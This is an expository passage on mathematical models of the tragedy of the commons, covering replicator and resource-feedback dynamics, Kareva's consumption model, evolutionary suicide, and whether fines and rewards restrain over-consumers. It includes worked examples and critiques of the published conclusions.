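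d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *qB*[*lx* + *h*(1 − *x*)]

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(π_L − π_H).

Here *r* is the stock's growth rate, *K* is its size without fishing and *q* is the catch per unit of effort per unit of stock. The expression in square brackets is average effort. A user with effort *e* earns (*pqB* − *w*)*e*, where *p* is the price of fish and *w* is the cost of a unit of effort. High effort therefore earns more than low effort when the stock is above *w*/(*pq*), and less when it is below.

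Suppose *r*, *q* and *p* are 1, *K* is 100, *w* is 50, and the two efforts are 0.2 and 0.8. If everyone fished with low effort, the stock would settle at 80 and each user would earn 6. If the stock then stayed at 80, a high-effort user would always earn 24, and high effort would take over. But the stock falls as high-effort users spread, and it settles at 50, with half the users at each level of effort and nobody making a profit.

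When payoffs respond, low-effort users therefore survive, but the profit is still lost. Average effort is enough to predict the stock. If the efforts were 0.4 and 0.9 instead, four-fifths of users would end up at the low effort, but average effort would still be 0.5 and the stock would still be 50.

One might expect such a fishery to swing between plenty and scarcity. Tilman and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, it does not. They compare the gain from being the first to change strategy with the gain from changing after everyone else has. Let *G*₁ be the gain from being the first to fish hard when the stock is rich, which they call leading a "gold rush", and *G*₂ the gain from following one. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the gains from leading and following a move to restraint when the stock is poor. If leading pays in both cases, lasting cycles require *G*₂ and *M*₂ to be positive as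 well, and

*G*₂*M*₂ > *G*₁*M*₁.

The resource must also change slowly enough compared with the users' strategies. In the simple fishery, a user's profit depends on the stock and not on how many others have switched, so *G*₁ equals *G*₂, *M*₁ equals *M*₂ and the condition fails. Cycles can appear if users become more efficient at a method as more people practise it, because followers then gain more than leaders.

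Weitz and colleagues had found the same inequality in a model where cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it. Defection is dominant when the environment is rich, and cooperation when it is depleted. If the inequality holds, defectors spread through the rich environment and ruin it, cooperators take over and restore it, and defectors return. Each swing comes closer to complete depletion. If the inequality is reversed, the population settles into a mix of both strategies. How fast the environment changes does not matter in this model, because the environment has no growth or decay of its own.

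Both models use one resource level for everybody. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) instead studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the resource can differ from place to place, and also finds oscillations.

A resource that responds to the players' behavior can also make the outcome worse. *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* (2017) considers microbes in a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients. Cooperators supply a substance that all the microbes need to grow, and cheaters do not. The paper proves that even a very small number of cheaters causes the whole population to die out, because the cheaters outgrow the cooperators and the substance runs out.

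The replicator equation tracks only each strategy's share of the population, so it cannot show the population's size. If everyone defects, the defectors' share is 1 whether there are a million of them or ten. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) distinguishes a "collapsing" tragedy, in which the resource disappears, from a "component" tragedy, in which selfish competition lowers average fitness but the group survives. Its example of the first is the Cape honey bee, whose workers can make the colony collapse by reproducing instead of helping. Its example of the second is *Melipona* bees, where more individuals become queens than would be best for the colony, but the colony survives. A table of fixed payoffs can show that defectors win, but not which kind of tragedy follows.

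### Players who never become alike

Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Tanaka (2025), in *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications*, model a commons whose users differ permanently. Each user has a type *y* between 0 and 1 and chooses a harvest *z* between 0 and 1. In their main example, the payoff is

*z*[(1 + 2*y*)/α² − 4],

where α is the average harvest of all users. Higher types put more weight on the benefit of harvesting, and everyone's benefit falls as the average harvest rises. There is a separate replicator equation for each type, so a choice spreads if it does better than the average choice among users of that type.

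When harvests start out evenly spread, the users separate. Those with high *y* move towards taking as much as they can, and those with low *y* towards taking nothing. Yoshioka and colleagues also studied users who look ahead and found the same separation, which was nearly complete when users gave enough weight to the future. A small fine for harvesting 0.75 or more changed little, but a large one led users to harvest amounts close to that threshold.

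Under the payoff formula, treating every user as the average type overstates the harvest. In the long run, a user of type *y* harvests fully if 1 + 2*y* is greater than 4α², where α is the average harvest, and harvests nothing otherwise. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1, the dividing line is at about 0.35, so 65 percent of users take everything they can and the average harvest is 0.65. If every user had the average type, 0.5, the average harvest would be about 0.71. The two results differ because the harvest depends on the type at the dividing line, much as the stock in Clark's fishery depends on the second most efficient fleet.

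The users in this model change their harvests, but the number of users of each type stays the same, and the harvest affects only current payoffs. Heavy harvesters therefore cannot become so numerous that they exhaust the resource, as they can in the model by Kareva and colleagues.

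## A population whose members consume at different rates

The model by Kareva and colleagues was developed from one that Krakauer, Page and Erwin published in *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction* (2009). Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their environment. Kareva's dissertation, *Niche Construction, Sustainability and Evolutionary Ecology of Cancer* (2012), gives the example of earthworms, whose burrows carry organic material into the soil. The material feeds microbes and changes the soil's chemistry, so later generations of worms live in different soil from their ancestors.

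In *Transitional regimes as early warning signals in resource dependent competition models*, Kareva, Castillo-Chavez and Berezovskaya (2012) modeled individuals who draw on a shared resource and help to restore it, but differ in how much they take relative to what they restore. They first worked out what happens when everyone consumes at the same rate, then let the rates vary. In their version, nobody punishes over-consumers.

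### The two equations

Each individual inherits a consumption rate, *c*, and keeps it for life. Someone with a *c* of 1 takes exactly as much as they restore. Let *x*ᵢ be the number of individuals of type *i*, whose consumption rate is *c*ᵢ. Let *N* be the whole population, *m* its mean consumption rate and *z* the amount of the resource. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *rx*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *N*/(*kz*))

d*z*/d*t* = γ + *eN*(1 − *m*)/(*N* + *z*) − δ*z*.

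The first equation is a form of logistic growth, in which a population grows quickly while it is small and slows as it nears the number its environment can support, which here depends on the resource. The constant *k* converts units of resource into individuals, so *N*/(*kz*) measures crowding, and *r* sets the pace of growth. A type grows while its consumption rate is higher than the crowding and shrinks while it is lower.

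In the second equation, γ is a constant inflow, like rain into a reservoir, and δ is the rate at which the resource decays by itself. The middle term is the consumers' effect. Each individual's contribution is proportional to 1 − *c*, which is positive for under-consumers and negative for over-consumers, and these contributions add up to *N*(1 − *m*). The constant *e* sets how strongly consumers affect the resource. Because *N*/(*N* + *z*) is between 0 and 1, the effect levels off in a large population, and however many over-consumers there are, they remove less than *e*(*m* − 1) per unit of time.

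The resource can be almost anything that consumers both use and replenish. *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* mentions nutrients, energy and, for financial systems, money.

Crowding affects every type equally, so an individual with a consumption rate 0.1 higher grows faster by 0.1*r*, whatever the others do and however little of the resource is left. Defectors in Dawes's game have the same kind of constant advantage. In the fishery of Tilman and colleagues, by contrast, high effort stops being an advantage when the stock runs low.

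### When everyone consumes at the same rate

If there is only one type, *m* equals *c*. The population stops changing when *N* = *kcz*. Suppose that *r*, *k*, *e*, γ and δ are all 1, as in the first of the two sets of values that Kareva uses for examples. The resource then stops changing when

*z* = (1 + 2*c* − *c*²)/(1 + *c*).

This is positive as long as *c* is below 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

| Consumption rate | Population at equilibrium | Resource at equilibrium |
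|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.3 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The population is largest when everyone over-consumes a little, because the inflow makes up for what they take. Above a rate of about 1.3, greedier consumers reduce both the population and the resource.

An equilibrium can exist without lasting, since a small disturbance may grow instead of dying out. Crowding and decay both work against disturbances, but over-consumption amplifies them. If the resource dips, *N*/(*N* + *z*) rises, so over-consumers remove more just when less is left. With all the parameters at 1, the equilibrium is stable as long as

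*c*(*c* − 1) < (1 + *c*)²(1 + 2*c* − *c*²),

which holds up to a *c* of about 2.31.

From some starting points, the system may not reach even a stable equilibrium. When consumers vastly outnumber the units of resource, *N*/(*N* + *z*) is close to 1 and they remove almost *c* − 1 units of resource per unit of time. The inflow adds 1, so the resource can recover from any low point if *c* is below 2. If *c* is above 2, the resource may run out before the population shrinks enough for it to recover. In general, this threshold is 1 + γ/*e*.

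| Consumption rate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Population and resource settle at the equilibrium from any start |
| 2 to 2.31 | They settle or collapse, depending on where they start |
| 2.31 to 2.41 | The equilibrium is unstable, and they collapse |
| Above 2.41 | There is no positive equilibrium, and they collapse |

In the upper part of the second range, a closed loop surrounds the equilibrium. A population that starts inside the loop spirals in towards the equilibrium, and one that starts outside it collapses. The loop shrinks to nothing as *c* approaches 2.31, so smaller and smaller disturbances can cause a collapse.

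Published summaries of the model describe a sequence from safe coexistence through oscillation to collapse, but the example above has no lasting oscillation. Kareva proves that lasting oscillation requires a decay rate more than 5 + √24 (about 9.9) times *r*. In the second set of example values, γ is 7.72, δ is 22 and the rest are 1. The equilibrium is stable up to a consumption rate of about 9.0, and just above that rate the population can rise and fall indefinitely without dying out.

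Kareva concludes that a population can endure greedier consumers when the resource decays quickly. The second set of values allows greedier consumers because its inflow is almost eight times as large, not because its resource decays faster. The decay rate does not affect whether a positive equilibrium exists. If δ rises from 1 to 22 while everything else stays at 1, the equilibrium loses stability at a lower consumption rate, about 2.14 instead of 2.31. Kareva is right that the limit rises with the inflow and falls as consumers become more effective at changing the resource. Doubling γ from 1 to 2, for example, raises the highest consumption rate with a positive equilibrium from 2.41 to 3.56.

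### The Reduction theorem

*The HKV method of solving of replicator equations* (Karev, 2012) sets out the Reduction theorem, which removes the need for a separate equation for each type. The theorem applies when each type's growth rate is a sum of its fixed traits, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all types. The weights can vary with time and with the state of the whole population.

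The growth rate in the Kareva model has this form, since it is *r* times *c* minus a crowding term that everyone shares. The method takes five steps:

1. Define a new variable, *q*, that keeps a running total of the crowding. It starts at zero and grows at the rate *rN*/(*kz*).

2. Divide the equation for each type by *x*ᵢ, which gives a growth rate of *rc*ᵢ − d*q*/d*t*. Integrating this gives *x*ᵢ(*t*) = *x*ᵢ(0)e^(*rc*ᵢ*t* − *q*).

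3. Add up all the types. If *p*ᵢ(0) is the share of type *i* at the start, the total is *N*(*t*) = *N*(0)e^(−*q*)*M*(*t*), where *M*(*t*) is the sum of *p*ᵢ(0)e^(*rc*ᵢ*t*) over all types. For a continuous range of rates, an integral replaces the sum.

4. Divide a type's number by the total to find its share, *p*ᵢ(*t*) = *p*ᵢ(0)e^(*rc*ᵢ*t*)/*M*(*t*). The shares give the mean, *m*.

5. Put *N* and *m* into the equations for *q* and *z*.

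Two equations remain, however many types there are. Karev calls variables like *q* "keystone" variables. Kareva (2018), in *Using mathematical modeling to ask meaningful biological questions*, compares them to keystone species, which affect an ecosystem far more than one would expect from their numbers. The drawback of the method is that time now appears explicitly in the equations, so the usual techniques for finding equilibria and testing their stability no longer apply. Researchers normally have to solve the equations numerically.

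The formula for the shares contains neither *q* nor *z*, so the make-up of the population at any later time depends only on its initial make-up, whether the resource is plentiful or almost gone.

The same formula shows how the mean changes. Each share obeys the replicator equation, here d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *rp*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *m*). Multiplying this by *c*ᵢ and adding up the types gives

d*m*/d*t* = *r*(the mean of *c*² − *m*²) = *r* × the variance of *c*.

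The variance is positive as long as more than one type remains, so the mean keeps rising towards the highest rate in the population. Kareva describes it as "traveling" through the regimes of the one-type model. She calls the result a case of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which relates the speed of natural selection to the amount of variation.

### One heavy consumer in a hundred

Let all the parameters be 1 again, and suppose that 99 percent of the population has a consumption rate of 0.5 and 1 percent has a rate of 2.5. The mean rate starts at 0.52, far below any dangerous level. The heavy consumers' growth rate is higher by 2, so the ratio of heavy to light consumers is e^(2*t*)/99. The two types are equally common at about *t* = 2.3. The mean passes 2 at about *t* = 2.8 and 2.31 at about *t* = 3.4.

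The table follows the population from the point where light consumers alone would be at equilibrium.

| Time | Share of heavy consumers | Mean rate | Variance | Population | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.11 | 0.63 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 97% | 2.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

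The resource runs out at about *t* = 4.8, and the population dies with it. More than half of the light consumers are already gone by *t* = 3, when the total population is still growing.

Starting with fewer heavy consumers only delays the outcome. If they began as one in a million instead of one in a hundred, they would reach half the population at about *t* = 6.9.

The equations for *N* and *z* depend on the mix of types only through its mean, so the mean is enough to calculate how fast the population and the resource are changing at any given moment. Forecasting them requires knowing more about the mix, because the change in the mean depends on the variance, the change in the variance depends on how lopsided the distribution is, and so on.

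A population that survives and one that collapses can have nearly the same mean and variance. Suppose half of a population consumes at 0.32 and the other half at 0.72. Its mean is 0.52 and its variance is 0.04, the same to two decimal places as in the population with one heavy consumer in a hundred. But its mean cannot rise above 0.72, so it survives indefinitely. A population survives if the highest rate present is below 2. If that rate is above 2.41, the population eventually collapses, and the rest of the distribution determines how soon.

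### Do mixed populations last longer?

Kareva concludes that, under the same initial conditions, a heterogeneous population survives longer than a homogeneous one. The 2018 paper repeats the claim and explains it by saying that under-consumers delay the collapse by "subsidizing" the over-consumers. The evidence is a figure that compares mixed populations, whose rates range from zero up to a maximum, with uniform populations in which every member consumes at that maximum.

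The two-type example is consistent with the result of that comparison. If everyone had a rate of 2.5 from the start, the resource would run out at about *t* = 2.1 instead of 4.8. The resource lasts longer in the mixed population partly because the under-consumers restore some of it and partly because there are so few heavy consumers at the start.

A fairer way to test the effect of variation is to compare the mixed population with a uniform one that has the same starting mean. If everyone consumed at a rate of 0.52, selection would have no variance to act on. The population would settle at about 0.61, with the resource at 1.16, and persist indefinitely. By this comparison, the mixed population dies out because its members' rates vary.

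The answer also reverses for one of Kareva's own starting distributions, in which rates run from 0 to 2.5 but most individuals are near the bottom and the mean is 0.1. The resource would be safe indefinitely if everyone kept to 0.1. Instead, with *r* equal to 1, the mean doubles to 0.2 by *t* = 5, reaches 1.25 at *t* = 10 and passes 2.31 soon after *t* = 15.

Kareva also tried a distribution with no upper limit on consumption, in which a tiny fraction of individuals have enormous rates. The mean rate is then 1/(10 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 10. Kareva calls such rates unrealistic and prefers the version with a limit. Karev found the same problem in a model of world population that predicted an infinite number of people in about 2025. The prediction resulted from allowing some individuals to reproduce at unlimited rates.

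### Evolutionary suicide

Evolutionary suicide is extinction caused by a trait that selection favours. In the two-type example, heavy consumers keep a growth advantage of 2 over light ones throughout, even as the resource disappears, so no change in the mix of types slows the decline. When crowding exceeds 2.5, both types are dying, but the light consumers are dying faster.

Kareva's examples are parasites, bacteria and cancer cells that exploit their host so efficiently that they destroy it. They depend on one resource and cannot move to another in time. Kareva's *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* (2011) models tumour cells that break down sugar inefficiently but release lactic acid, which is toxic to their neighbours. In one simulation the cell population grows at first, then dies out once these cells make up about a tenth of it, because the acid kills cells faster than they can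 multiply.

How much over-consumption a population can survive depends on whether the resource has a source outside the population. If the inflow γ is zero, the equilibrium in the Kareva model is positive only when *c* is below 1. Any over-consumers, however rare at first, would then eventually destroy the population. The microbes in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* are in this position. Their cooperators can persist alone but are the only source of an enzyme that all the microbes need. If the inflow is 1, however, a population made up entirely of moderate over-consumers can survive in the Kareva model.

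Suicide also depends on the exact form of the growth law. Kareva, Morin and Castillo-Chavez (2015), in *Resource Consumption, Sustainability, and Cancer*, acknowledge that the model favours the highest consumption rate "by construction". They compare it with a variant, also from Krakauer, Page and Erwin, in which type *i* grows at the rate

*rc*ᵢ(1 − *N*/(*kz*)).

A high *c* now speeds up growth when *N* is below *kz* and decline when *N* is above it. When *N* equals *kz*, every type stops growing or declining, so the shares stop changing. Kareva and colleagues call this variant self-regulating.

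If the population starts at 0.1, with the same 1 percent of heavy consumers and all parameters equal to 1, the heavy consumers take over under the original law and the resource collapses. Under the variant, the population settles with about 54 percent heavy consumers, a mean rate of 1.58 and a resource of 0.71. Karev obtained a similar result for types that grow at different rates towards a fixed limit. Every type present at the start is still there at the end, which Karev calls "survival of everybody".

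For uniform populations, the two laws produce the same sequence of regimes, with the boundaries in different places. Uniform populations therefore give a researcher little reason to prefer one law to the other, but whether a mixed population survives can depend on which law applies.

### Warning signs

The population and the resource can look healthy while the share of heavy consumers grows. In the two-type example, by *t* = 2 the population has grown by more than a third and the resource has fallen by only 8 percent, but the mean consumption rate has more than doubled. Kareva therefore proposes using the mean as an early warning of collapse, alongside signs ecologists already look for, such as successive measurements becoming more alike.

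A rising mean does not by itself signal danger, because the mean rises in every mixed population under this growth law. If the heavy consumers in the example had a rate of 1.5 instead of 2.5, the mean would climb from 0.51 to 1.5, and both the population and the resource would survive. An observer needs to know how close the mean is to the boundary and, above all, whether any type's rate exceeds it. In the model, the observer can check this from the highest rate present, long before the mean has moved.

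Kareva and colleagues suggested the variance of consumption rates as a second sign. They simulated three populations in which punishment was too weak to prevent collapse. In two of them, the variance rose rapidly and then dropped sharply before the collapse. In the third, which lasted longest, the variance fell without a spike. They note that the idea needs more work.

The variance must spike when a rare type takes over, because it rises as the population becomes mixed and falls as the population becomes uniform again. In the two-type example, it peaks at 1 at *t* = 2.3, about 2.5 units of time before the resource runs out. But it would also rise and fall if the heavy consumers had a rate of 1.5, which would not cause a collapse. The spike therefore shows that one type is replacing another, but not whether a collapse will follow.

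More familiar indicators have a similar weakness. Ecologists often look for growing fluctuations in a population or resource over time, which differ from variation in *c* among individuals. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi and colleagues (2013) tested two such indicators, variance over time and the similarity of successive measurements, in ecosystem models that included a classic model of overharvesting. They found that both could rise before gradual changes as well as sudden collapses.

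Oscillation is a third possible sign. Kareva and colleagues proposed that it could predict collapse, and one of the published simulations supports this. In that population, consumption rates range from 0 to 2.33, just past the limit of 2.31. The population grows, appears to stabilise, begins to oscillate and then collapses. The mean consumption rate rises so slowly near its maximum that it takes about 50 units of time to get from 2.2 to the limit, which gives oscillations time to develop.

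The two-type population shows no such warning sign. Its mean goes from 2 to 2.31 in about 0.6 units of time, and the population rises once and then falls. The boundaries of the one-type model describe where a population would end up if its mean stopped changing, so they are a better guide when the mix changes slowly than when one type suddenly takes over.

Kareva also cites a study by Dakos and colleagues of eight abrupt ancient climate shifts, each of which followed a period of slowing fluctuations. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because consumers with different inherited appetites did not cause those shifts, and many kinds of systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

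### What the model leaves out

The consumption rate in the model is a permanent, inherited trait. Nobody learns, imitates a neighbour or cuts back when the resource runs low. This describes many microbes reasonably well over a short period, but it poorly describes fishers or herders, who can change their behaviour within a season. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) shows how much such a change can matter. In one simulation using HANDY, a model of how human societies use up natural resources, a society is on its way to collapse when a parameter that sets the rate of extraction from renewable resources falls from 2 to 1.2. The population keeps shrinking for a time, which eases pressure on the resource, and then both recover and reach a steady state. In the Kareva model, average consumption can fall only if heavy consumers grow more slowly than light ones,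 which the growth law rules out unless someone intervenes.

The model also has no geography. Everyone shares one resource, so under-consumers cannot escape over-consumers or benefit more than over-consumers do from restoring it. Kareva acknowledges that the Reduction theorem cannot handle differences between places. *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction* (2020), which studies niche construction across a changing landscape, argues that these differences matter. Stirring a laboratory culture spreads the benefits of niche construction to every cell, whereas natural populations live in scattered patches. If over-consumers ruin only the patch they live in, under-consumers elsewhere may survive and later recolonise it.

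Finally, every type must be present from the beginning, even if only in a minute quantity, because the model has no mutation to introduce a greedier consumer later. A population whose highest rate is 1.5 is therefore safe forever in the model, though a real one might not be. The model also treats numbers as continuous, so a type that makes up one millionth of the population will eventually take over if it has the highest rate. In a real population of a thousand, that share would be a thousandth of an individual, so the type would not exist. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) avoids both problems by starting from individual births and deaths. It proves that, as the population becomes very large, this random process approaches a deterministic model in which types can still die out and new ones can emerge as the environment slowly changes.

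## Punishing over-consumers and rewarding under-consumers

In Dawes's dollar game, defecting is worth $88 more to a player than cooperating. Either a $90 fine on each defector or a $90 reward for each cooperator would make cooperation dominant, because only the difference between the two payoffs affects the choice. But if all ten players respond by cooperating, nobody pays the fine, while the rewards come to $900, and universal cooperation is worth only $200 more to the group than universal defection.

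Over-consumers in the Kareva model cannot respond to a fine by taking less, since each type keeps its consumption rate for life. A fine can only slow their growth. *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* adds a term for this, *f*(*c*), so that type *i* grows at the rate

*rc*ᵢ + *f*(*c*ᵢ) − *rN*/(*kz*).

The new term is positive for under-consumers, negative for over-consumers and zero for those who take exactly what they restore. Crowding still affects every type equally, and the equation for the resource stays the same.

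### Three schedules of rewards and fines

Kareva and colleagues tried three forms of *f*(*c*).

| *f*(*c*) | Reward at *c* = 0 | Fine at *c* = 2.5 | How the fine grows with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*) | *a* | 0.43*a* | Levels off and never reaches *a* |
| *a*(1 − *c*)³ | *a* | 3.4*a* | More and more steeply |
| ρ(1 − *c*^η) | ρ | ρ(2.5^η − 1) | Ever more slowly if η is below 1, ever faster if η is above 1 |

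They call the first function moderate punishment and the second severe punishment with generous reward. The second name fits only the heaviest consumers, because for the same *a*, the second function gives a smaller reward than the first to every type between 0 and 1, and a smaller fine until *c* reaches about 1.62.

### Can a greedier newcomer invade?

Adaptive dynamics is a method for working out whether a rare newcomer can spread through a uniform population. Suppose everyone has the rate *c* and the population has stopped changing, so the crowding term equals *rc* + *f*(*c*). A newcomer with the rate *c*ₘ is too rare to affect the crowding, and therefore grows at the rate

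[*rc*ₘ + *f*(*c*ₘ)] − [*rc* + *f*(*c*)].

It invades if this is positive. When the newcomer differs only slightly from the residents, the result depends on the slope of *rc* + *f*(*c*), which is the selection gradient:

*r* + *f*′(*c*).

For the first function, the gradient is *r* − 2*a*/(1 + *c*)², which is zero at *c* = √(2*a*/*r*) − 1. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 2, that point is *c* = 1. The gradient is negative below the point and positive above it, so consumption evolves away from it in both directions. Kareva and colleagues label the point "convergence stable", but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* defines a convergence stable point as one that evolution gradually approaches from nearby.

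A population can evolve toward a point and then split in two there, as Geritz (1998) showed and as happens in the model by Killingback, Doebeli and Hauert. That cannot happen here, because a newcomer's advantage is the difference between two values of the same function, *rc* + *f*(*c*). The population therefore evolves toward a point only if it is a local peak of that function, and no nearby type can invade a peak.

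The second function has a gradient of *r* − 3*a*(1 − *c*)², which is zero at 1 − √(*r*/3*a*) and at 1 + √(*r*/3*a*). As Kareva and colleagues say, the lower point repels and the upper one attracts. They also say that this function lets moderate over-consumers invade only in a small region around *c* = 1, but greedier newcomers can invade anywhere between the two points. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, that range includes every value of *c* from 0 to 2.29.

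### Which type wins in a mixed population

When many types are present from the start, each type's share under the Reduction theorem is now proportional to its initial share times e^([*rc* + *f*(*c*)]*t*), so the type with the highest *rc* + *f*(*c*) eventually takes over, however rare it was at first.

That type can also maintain its numbers under more crowding than any other. Diekman (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, calls the general result the pessimization principle: if organisms experience their environment through a single condition, selection makes that condition worse. Without fines or rewards, the greediest type tolerates the most crowding, but a well-chosen *f*(*c*) can give that advantage to a more restrained type.

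The study doesn't give the winners for particular doses, but they follow from this rule. Let all the parameters be 1 and let *c* run from 0 to 2.5, as in the main simulations. Under the first function, *rc* + *f*(*c*) has no peak inside this range, so either type 0 or type 2.5 must win. Type 0 scores *a* and type 2.5 scores 2.5 − 3*a*/7, so type 0 wins if *a* is above 1.75 and type 2.5 wins if it is below.

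Under the second function there is a peak at

*c* = 1 + √(1/(3*a*)),

which is always an over-consumer. The peak comes within the range once *a* exceeds 0.148, and it stays higher than type 0's score until *a* reaches 4/3.

| *a* in the second function | Winning type | Population at equilibrium | Resource at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | None | None |
| 0.17 | 2.40 | 0.15, unstable | 0.08, unstable |
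| 0.2 | 2.29 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.60 |

The equilibrium becomes stable when *a* reaches about 0.18. Even then, the population may collapse from unfavorable starting conditions unless the winner's rate is below 2, which requires *a* to be above one-third.

### Two doses with different results

Kareva and colleagues ran their simulations from three starting distributions of consumption rates. One was the low-consumption distribution, with a mean of about 0.1, and the others were Beta distributions, shaped like smooth humps, with means of about 0.71 and 1.25. They tested the first function on the low-consumption distribution with *a* set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and only 2 restrained the over-consumers. They tested the second function on the population with a mean of 1.25, using values of 0, 0.1, 0.17 and 0.2, and only 0.2 worked.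 At 0.17 the population oscillated briefly and then collapsed.

From these results they concluded that severe punishment achieves the same effect with only about a tenth of the dose. The two doses compared are the first values they tried above the thresholds of 1.75 and 0.18, and the surviving populations are very different.

| | First function, *a* = 2 | Second function, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
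| Reward for type 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Fine for type 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Winning type | 0 | 2.29 |
| Final population | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| Final resource | 1.67 | 0.16 |

The fine for the heaviest consumers is nearly the same in both cases, but the reward falls to a tenth, and without the reward the over-consumers win. Type 0 wins only if *a* is above 1.33 with the second function, compared with 1.75 with the first. The second threshold is lower, but by far less than a factor of ten.

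Predictions from a uniform population can also be wrong for a mixed one. Suppose everyone starts at 1.25 under the first function with *a* = 2, and mutations are small. The gradient is positive there, so consumption rises step by step. In a mixed population with the same mean and types spread from 0 to 2.5, the mean also rises at first, but the types near zero grow fastest and eventually take over. A uniform population cannot reach those types by small mutations because the types in between score low, whereas the mixed population contains them from the start.

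### What the starting mix changes

Kareva and colleagues found that the dose of punishment needed varied with the starting distribution, and they advise matching punishment to the make-up of the population. But all three distributions contain types across the whole range, so for any given dose the same type eventually wins. The starting mix affects how long that takes and whether the resource survives until then.

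Suppose a population has only types 0 and 2.5, with the first function at *a* = 2, and both the population and the resource start at 1. If half the population is of each type, the mean type starts at 1.25 and falls steadily, and the resource never runs out. If 99 percent are heavy consumers, the resource is gone by about *t* = 2.5. The light consumers are growing faster, but by then they are still less than 3 percent of the population, and they would not reach half until about *t* = 13.

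A doomed population can also look safe for a long time. At *a* = 1.7, just under the threshold, the heavy consumers grow faster than the light ones by only 0.07 per unit of time. Starting from 1 percent of the population, they need about 64 units to reach half. Someone who ran a shorter simulation could wrongly conclude that the dose had worked.

With the third function, the outcome depends heavily on the range of types. Kareva and colleagues simulated it with ρ = 0.6 and η = 1.2, trying all three distributions on ranges from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 4. Populations that started with more over-consumers did worse. But *rc* + *f*(*c*) peaks at about 5.2 for these values, beyond both ranges, so the type that consumes the most eventually takes over in all six populations, and none can last. Raising ρ to 0.83 would move the peak to 1, where individuals restore exactly what they take.

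Fines and rewards can also let several types coexist, which Kareva and colleagues describe as under-consumers supporting over-consumers. Types coexist when they tie on *rc* + *f*(*c*). The first and third functions allow ties between two types, and the second allows ties between three. For example, under the second function with *a* = 1, types with rates of 0.121, 0.791 and 2.088 all score 0.8, so their shares stay at their starting values. This coexistence is fragile, since a type with a rate of 1.58 would score 1.38 and displace all three.

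### Can rewards work alone?

Kareva and colleagues conclude that one should not expect reward alone to prevent the tragedy, but none of their functions is a pure reward, and raising ρ in the third raises both the fines and the rewards. They do show that very greedy types can invade when the fines grow too slowly.

As in any replicator equation, only differences between types affect which one wins. Under the first function with *a* = 2, the largest fine is 0.86, so adding that much to every type's growth rate would remove all the fines without changing the winner. For type 0 to beat a type with the rate *C*, it needs

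*f*(0) − *f*(*C*) > *rC*.

With *r* = 1 and *C* = 2.5, the gap must be more than 2.5, and any part of it can come from rewards. Type 0 therefore wins if under-consumers receive a reward of *b*(1 − *c*) with *b* above 2.5, even if no one is fined.

The conclusion does hold if newcomers can be greedy without limit, because some type will always gain more from consuming than the largest reward offers. The first function has the same weakness despite its fines. At *a* = 2, any type with a rate above 3 would beat type 0. A fine that grows faster than consumption can stop any type, which is the study's best argument for punishment.

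Rewards and fines also affect population size differently. Replacing fines with rewards makes every type grow faster, which helps the resource if the winning type restores it and harms the resource if that type depletes it. Under the second function with *a* = 0.2, if everyone received enough extra growth to cancel the largest fine, type 2.29 would still win, but the resource would settle at 0.07 instead of 0.16.

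In the model, rewards raise the recipients' growth without reducing anyone else's, and fines go to no one. Under the first function with *a* = 2, everyone ends up receiving the full reward indefinitely, and no over-consumers are left to fine.

### A fine cannot correct a bad quota

Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, studied users who can change their behaviour. Each of *N* users may take a legal share of a renewable resource, and the share shrinks in proportion to the stock. Violators take more than this by a fraction α. An inspector catches a violator with probability *p* and imposes a fine β. If *y* is the stock as a fraction of its maximum and *b* is the legal share when the stock is full, the fraction *x* of users who obey changes according to

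d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*p*β − α*by*).

Users start to obey when the expected fine, *p*β, exceeds the extra catch from disobeying, α*by*. This extra catch shrinks as the stock falls, unlike the over-consumer's advantage in the Kareva model.

The table uses Chen and Szolnoki's example values, in which law-abiding users of a full resource take half of it per unit of time and violators take 50% more than law-abiding users. The outcomes follow from their formulas.

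| Growth rate of the resource | Expected fine | Users who obey | Stock, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | All | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | All | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | All | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | None | 25% |

In the first row, everyone obeys and the resource still disappears because the legal share is more than the resource can replace, so a larger fine would not help. A fast-growing resource survives even when everyone breaks the rule. Enforcement matters most at growth rates in between, where it determines whether users keep a useful stock or almost nothing.

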